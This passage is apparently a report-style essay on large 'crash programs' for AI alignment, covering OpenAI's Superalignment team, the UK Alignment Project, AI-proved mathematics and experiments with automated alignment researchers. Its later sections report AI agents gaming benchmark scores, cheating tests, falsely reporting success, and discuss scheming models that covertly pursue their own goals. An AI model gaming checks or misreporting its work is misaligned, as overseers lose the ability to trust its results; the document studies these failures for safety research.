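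Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) combined the two kinds of program. Hammond wanted the government to make the leading AI companies cooperate on safety and to move the riskiest training runs into government data centers cut off from the internet. He also wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, so that researchers could see dangerous behavior years in advance.

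Hammond's plan would give researchers stronger models to test their techniques on. But the project would have to create the systems it was meant to protect people from, and Hammond accepted some risk of accidentally producing a superintelligence. He also thought that deliberately training AI models to be bad was too risky for a private company. Anthropic has since done a mild version of such training for its auditing experiments, so at least part of the plan didn't need a government.

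### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment work. They aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over the same four years.

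OpenAI began its announcement by saying that it needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs", whereas George Low's group had told NASA in 1961 that a Moon landing required none. OpenAI was optimistic because early experiments looked promising and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It also considered alignment fundamentally a machine-learning problem, so other machine-learning experts could switch to working on it.

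According to a footnote, the team would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community" with evidence and arguments to count as having succeeded. That is a reasonable standard for a scientific claim, but this community doesn't agree on what alignment means, so it could have been very hard to decide whether the team had succeeded.

The team published its main result that December. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise a model smarter than they are. They had no such model, so they used a weak AI model in place of the person:

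1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and that best result the large model had closed:

gap recovered = (large model on weak labels − small model) / (best result − small model)

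Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75 percent, and the best result is 90 percent. The large model has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half of the gap. If it had copied its supervisor's mistakes, it would have recovered nothing.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. It did much worse at learning to be a reward model, the task closest to how developers align their products. Burns and colleagues concluded that preference training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further progress.

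They also explained why the experiment might overstate how well the method works. GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of text by people who could already do these tasks, so its ability may have been easier to bring out than a superhuman one would be. Future models may also be better at imitating human supervisors, including their errors, than GPT-4 was at imitating a smaller model.

The team also tried to enlarge the field. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, offered $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* to outside researchers, including people who had never worked on alignment. Graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship. In June 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) thanked Sutskever and Leike for creating the environment that made the research possible. The paper was about the same interpretability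 technique that disappointed Nanda's team.

### Why the team ended

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs within the company.

OpenAI described this as a reorganization. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said the change had begun "weeks ago". Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, arguing that safety work shouldn't be done in isolation. Critics of such moves argued that a separate team is the best way to make sure that safety gets resources and a say in decisions.

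Leike blamed the company's priorities. He said in a statement that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders had reached "a breaking point" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) supports that complaint. Six people familiar with the team said it never got close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips, and one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. They said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more computing power. One source disagreed,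 saying the shortage had existed from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They wanted to focus on testing models under development more than on theories about how to make future ones safe. But they also wrote that much more capable systems would take "an enormous amount of foundational work" (quoted in Neowin).

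The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 5 percent a year, 20 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had ten times as much, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the total.

In a letter in the summer of 2024, several U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Altman answered that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV. The announcement partly supports this, because it said that many teams would contribute. But in it OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

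The competing accounts can all be partly true. A company that preferred to test its current models would have had less reason to give chips to a team studying future ones. The evidence is strongest for the shortage of computing power, but nobody knows whether more of it would have produced the breakthroughs.

OpenAI gave its Superalignment researchers a deadline but made no binding commitment to supply what they needed. It reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and the chips the team wanted could also be used to develop products, whereas NASA's Moon rockets had no more profitable use. Superalignment's four years would have run until July 2027, but the effort ended with more than three-quarters of that time left, so it provides very little evidence about whether researchers can solve alignment by a deadline.

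OpenAI may have lost some of its trained people as a result. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, the former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left within several months. They could continue that work elsewhere, but rebuilding a scattered team takes a long time.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project has since raised more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

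The projects come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- **Economics.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. They are also asking what an AI system should remember or forget.
- **Physics and training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on.
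- **A new kind of AI system.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The Alignment Project has no single goal or final deadline, so it isn't a crash program. It considers today's methods "likely insufficient" for future systems and is mostly building a stock of knowledge. The Stanford work, for example, addresses the gap in theory about which goals training will produce.

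Most of this is mission-directed basic research. The institute helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change rather than simply paying them to follow their curiosity. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a broader case for "blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organization's plans. Part of the argument is that outside researchers might find something useful if the methods AI companies now rely on stop working.

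The obvious objection to the fund is that its research may take too long. An algorithm can be put into use much faster than the nine years typical in Project Hindsight, but researchers still have to get a new theory of training right, and then developers have to adopt it. The fund makes more sense if AGI is ten years away than if it is two.

### What a late program would need

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online forum post, considers a scenario in which leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away. A sponsor might then offer tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and recruit dozens of the best researchers. The post argues that this wouldn't be enough if the researchers started with the knowledge available when the post was written, because they wouldn't agree on what the problem was or have a shared roadmap for solving it.

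It argues that even 40 well-funded top scientists probably could not fill the gap in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. On this view, researchers should spend the time before a crash program narrowing down the problem and the possible approaches, so that a large team has something to develop.

The history of the bomb fits this fairly well. Frisch and Peierls changed the British government's view of the bomb with a few pages of reasoning, and thousands of engineers later built the factories. The argument applies less well to experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that anyone can repeat their setup with other pairs of models and other tasks, which means many groups could work on it at once. It would be harder to divide the work of deciding whether success in such experiments means anything for superhuman AI.

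A commenter on the post thinks the bomb's designers had a much easier planning problem in 1942 than alignment researchers do now. The designers mainly needed to know how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how quickly they could separate it, and could then divide the first by the second to estimate the time. For example, a plant that produced 1 kilogram a week would take about a year to make 50 kilograms, and nearly ten years to make 500. This makes success sound too certain, since nobody had yet built such a plant, but alignment researchers can't make even an uncertain estimate of this kind.

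Another commenter would try to extend the deadline. If researchers could read an AI system's internal beliefs and show that it expected a catastrophe, governments might agree to slow development, which could give alignment researchers 30 years instead of 5. This depends on an interpretability technique that would have to be ready in time.

### How large would a crash program be?

People who compare an alignment program with the Manhattan Project can get very different cost figures. Hammond puts the bomb's total cost at $24 billion in today's money. Chessen and Martell say that the bomb and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of the U.S. economy a year, which they equate to $100 billion a year now. Hammond's figure adjusts for inflation, while theirs also adjusts for today's much larger economy. Neither figure is wrong, but the second better supports a large budget.

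The bomb program's cheap early phase is a closer match for alignment today. The table converts the cost of that phase at the rate Ord used for the whole program, and the cost of the Alignment Project at the rate OpenAI used for its grant.

| Effort | Original amount | Approximate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb research in the three years before full commitment | $15 million | $250 million in 2016 money |
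| Whole bomb program | $1.83 billion | $30 billion in 2016 money |
| Superalignment's outside grants | $10 million | $10 million |
| The Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million |

The Alignment Project therefore has about a seventh as much money as the early bomb effort had, and somewhat less after allowing for inflation since 2016. But Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization, gave about $140 million to technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Including the AI companies' own research, the field may well be spending more than the early bomb effort did. By the end of 1941, that effort had convinced two independent committees that a bomb would work, whereas no comparable review has concluded that any particular method will align a superhuman AI system.

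Much more money may be coming, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Proposals from 2026 for spending on this scale include computing clusters reserved for safety research and salaries high enough to hire senior scientists away from AI companies. Some advocates want to spend the first billions on media campaigns and lobbying, because they think the research field is too small to use that much money.

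*The Launch Sequence*, a collection of plans from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, takes a more piecemeal approach. In January 2026 the institute invited proposals for ambitious AI projects, offering to turn each chosen idea into a detailed plan, find donors and help hire someone to run it. Earlier plans in the collection include a Defense Department program to test AI models for hidden behaviors and a map of the connections in a mammal's brain. The testing program could use existing auditing methods, while the brain map would mainly supply measurements for later researchers.

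Another 2026 idea is to offer billion-dollar prizes for solving key technical problems. Like Warp Speed's promise to buy vaccines, a prize would cost the donors little if everyone failed. But the donors would have to say in advance what a winning entry must do. They could do that if the task were finding faults planted in a model. If the prize were for "solving alignment", the judges would have to decide what that means after the entries came in.

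## Could AI systems produce the missing science before a deadline?

Past crash programs could speed up almost everything except basic science. The Manhattan Project could hire more construction workers but not many more first-rate physicists. The basic research examined in Project Hindsight typically took nine years to be used in a weapon's design.

AI systems might change this, because a crash program could run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it had the chips. In Ord's terms, a government could then buy insight as it already buys grind. OpenAI's Superalignment team was counting on this in 2023, when there was little evidence that AI could do original research. There is much more evidence now, mostly from mathematics.

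### Ninety years and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI started on September 1, 2026, by giving different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents first settled a related question about frictionless fluids in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other famous problems and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents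 started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

In November OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and many researchers expected the best possible method to take little more than *n*². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof puts the exponent for the best possible method at exactly 9/4. For tables with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about 3 × 10¹³ steps, compared with 10¹⁸ for the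 schoolbook method and the 10¹² that researchers had hoped for. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and within weeks an outside computer scientist had independently written it up with an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*).

These are successes that OpenAI chose to announce. When it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that it had tried other major problems without success, including the Millennium Prize problems (reported in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI solved one of those problems the next month, so a list of what AI can't do goes out of date quickly.

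### What the agents inherited

The agents could build on earlier research. In 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, proved that a fluid without friction can break down when an irregular force acts on it. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that broke down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI and a rival pair of mathematicians both relied heavily on this work.

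The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately. They had spent most of a year extending the Madrid method with help from AI models, and in August they got it to work with a smooth force for fluids without friction. Buckmaster says OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the same approach, which almost nobody else was using. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked the company whether its model had trained on them. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he got no answer at the time.

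OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It first said it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a later statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's agents had solved the frictionless problem in an entirely different way, though their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

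Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the drafts helped. But even if OpenAI is right on every point, the agents were completing an approach that people had started. Martínez-Zoroa had developed the techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, when most of the field was relying on computer simulations. OpenAI also learned from the rumor that problems of this kind might be solvable, and such news can help a great deal, as it helped the Soviet reactor physicists in 1943.

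The episode may also leave later researchers with less earlier work to build on. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warned that people will stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumor can trigger a huge AI effort to solve a problem.

### The argument that alignment is different

Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but the two could still trust it once the proof checker Lean had verified it. Most of the work of aligning an AI system has no comparable check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, argue that this could make automated alignment research catastrophically misleading.

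The plan they criticize goes generation by generation. Today's AI agents help researchers align the next model, that model helps align its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. Before each release, someone has to combine all the research into an estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the research simply fails and everyone knows it. Their worry is that honest agents and careful people could together conclude that a dangerous model is safe:

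1. Developers need an estimate of the risk that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one takes judgments that people systematically get wrong.
3. AI-written research will contain errors of judgment too, and people will find them harder to spot than human ones.
4. Developers can't safely wait for experience to expose the errors.

It follows that agents must make these judgments well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

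Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it show one. Deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one is much harder, because researchers can't observe what they care about and have to reason from proxies.

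Combining the evidence is another such judgment. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all report that it isn't. Each study would miss a scheming model 30 percent of the time and would never accuse an innocent one. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and the remaining risk is negligible. But suppose all ten rest on one theory of how models behave. If there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and that all ten studies would then miss the problem, the chance that the model is scheming is about

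(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent

That is more than 10,000 times the risk under independence, though none of the ten studies contained a mistake that a reviewer could find by reading that study alone.

People already make errors like this without AI, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from agents. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and they can write far more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Eventually their arguments may become too strange for people to follow.

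The prediction that AI errors will become harder to spot than human ones is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts. Agents do produce misleading work under pressure, then, but people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

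The argument depends most on the claim about experience. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists eventually gave up the idea because of experimental results. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned system. Developers have so far been able to find and correct misbehavior in released models, which means the argument doesn't fully apply yet. It will once a model can do irreversible harm, and developers may not know in advance which model that will be.

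### Two remedies and what they lack

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for judgments that people can't reliably grade. One is to train them on similar tasks that have known answers and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But the agent would learn only what the existing tests measure, so if those tests are poor, the training will be too. Researchers also couldn't check whether the skill had carried over unless they could judge the harder task. They would need a theory that predicts how training generalizes, and the lack of one is among the main gaps in the science of alignment.

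The other remedy, scalable oversight, is to break a hard judgment into pieces that people can judge. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person might have to settle only the one step that decides the argument. But some of the pieces will still be judgments that experts disagree about. The existing methods also assume that the pieces can be combined by straightforward logic. In a safety assessment, though, each piece is a probability, and the uncertainties overlap in ways nobody has worked out, as with the ten studies that shared a theory.

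Either remedy may still work despite these gaps. Breaking a judgment into parts helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and researchers can test that now by giving non-experts questions that experts can answer. They can also ask agents to continue real research projects whose outcomes the agents haven't seen. Both tests would show whether a method improves judgment on today's problems, but not whether it would work on arguments that no expert can follow.

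### Agents that did alignment research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the Superalignment team's problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They scored results as that team had, by the share of the gap that the stronger model closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

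That comparison flatters the agents. They could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, so the final test had become practice. Their results on new material are a fairer guide:

| Where the researchers tried the agents' methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat questions, where the agents developed them | 97 percent of the gap closed |
| Mathematics | 94 percent with the best method, 75 percent with another |
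| Computer code | 47 percent with the best method; the other made things worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No significant improvement |

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the last result may reflect a limited trial, since the researchers tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. It also says that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

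The agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and saw from the score which answer was correct. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify the entries because there was a right way to do the task.

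Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described the search for better post-training methods mentioned earlier. This time the agents never saw the test questions. They worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults, such as flattery and deception, and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. People had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a program could afford many attempts.

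One result suggests the agents don't need much direction on problems like these. In 30 runs the researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from, and in 30 others the agents chose their own. The two sets did about equally well.

A smaller trial came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version ended up scoring 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. But it was working to raise the score on the same audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

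Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of it was rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. The model that confirmed these cases, Claude Opus 4.8, was also the model the agents ran on. If copies of a model miss the same things, the true figure could be higher.

### Where the two sides disagree

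Anthropic's researchers don't claim that these experiments answer the question. Anthropic calls its April problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective score, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their results may not apply to research that people find hard to judge. Anthropic sells the models it was testing, but it published their failures as well as their successes.

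Wen and colleagues argue for going ahead partly because alignment has far more good ideas than researchers to try them. Handing well-defined problems to agents would free people to work on the vague ones. They also doubt that agents need good taste in research, since an agent that can try hundreds of ideas cheaply may stumble on what an expert would have guessed. The scarce skill would then be designing tests that agents can't game.

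Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply to Bowkis and colleagues that the danger arises when fallible people judge the agents' work, whereas fixed tests judged it in their own experiment. That is a fair reply about the search for methods. But somebody still has to decide what a better score on those tests implies about a model in use, and Bowkis and colleagues were concerned with that kind of judgment.

Anthropic's most ambitious hope is that progress on well-defined problems will lead to progress on fuzzier ones. If agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, people could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy research. This is close to the first remedy that Bowkis and colleagues consider, and it has the same weakness. A method that works when researchers know the answers might fail when they don't, and they would have no direct way to notice.

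The table sorts some alignment problems by whether anyone can check an answer.

| Problem | How someone can check an answer | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a safety method works under stated assumptions | A proof checker | Whether real systems meet the assumptions |
| Reducing a known fault, such as flattery | Tests the agents haven't seen | Whether the tests match behavior in use |
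| Training a strong model with a weak supervisor | Questions with known answers | Whether a weak model is a good stand-in for a person |
| Finding a hidden aim that researchers planted | The researchers know what it is | Whether accidental aims are as easy to find |
| Finding faults that nobody has thought of | Others can confirm a fault once someone finds it | Whether any remain |
| Estimating the overall risk of a new model | No safe check before release | Nearly everything |

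A crash program could start buying work on the first four problems now. AI mathematicians could be especially useful to groups such as RESI, which want to define safety exactly and then prove that a system meets the definition. But the Navier–Stokes agents started with an exact question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had published in 2000. Even then, as Quanta Magazine notes, a person had to confirm that the statement in Lean meant what mathematicians intended. The largest gap in alignment theory is the question of which goals a given kind of training will produce, and nobody has yet put that question in a form that a computer could check.

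Automation may also bring the deadline closer. Developers can usually measure a model's abilities directly, so agents working to make AI more capable get quick, reliable feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Their agents could try many ideas because each took about half an hour of training. At that rate, one agent could run at most 96 experiments in a row in 48 hours. Some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and if each experiment took two days, the same agent could run only one. More agents could run more experiments in parallel, but they would still have to wait for the results before learning from them.
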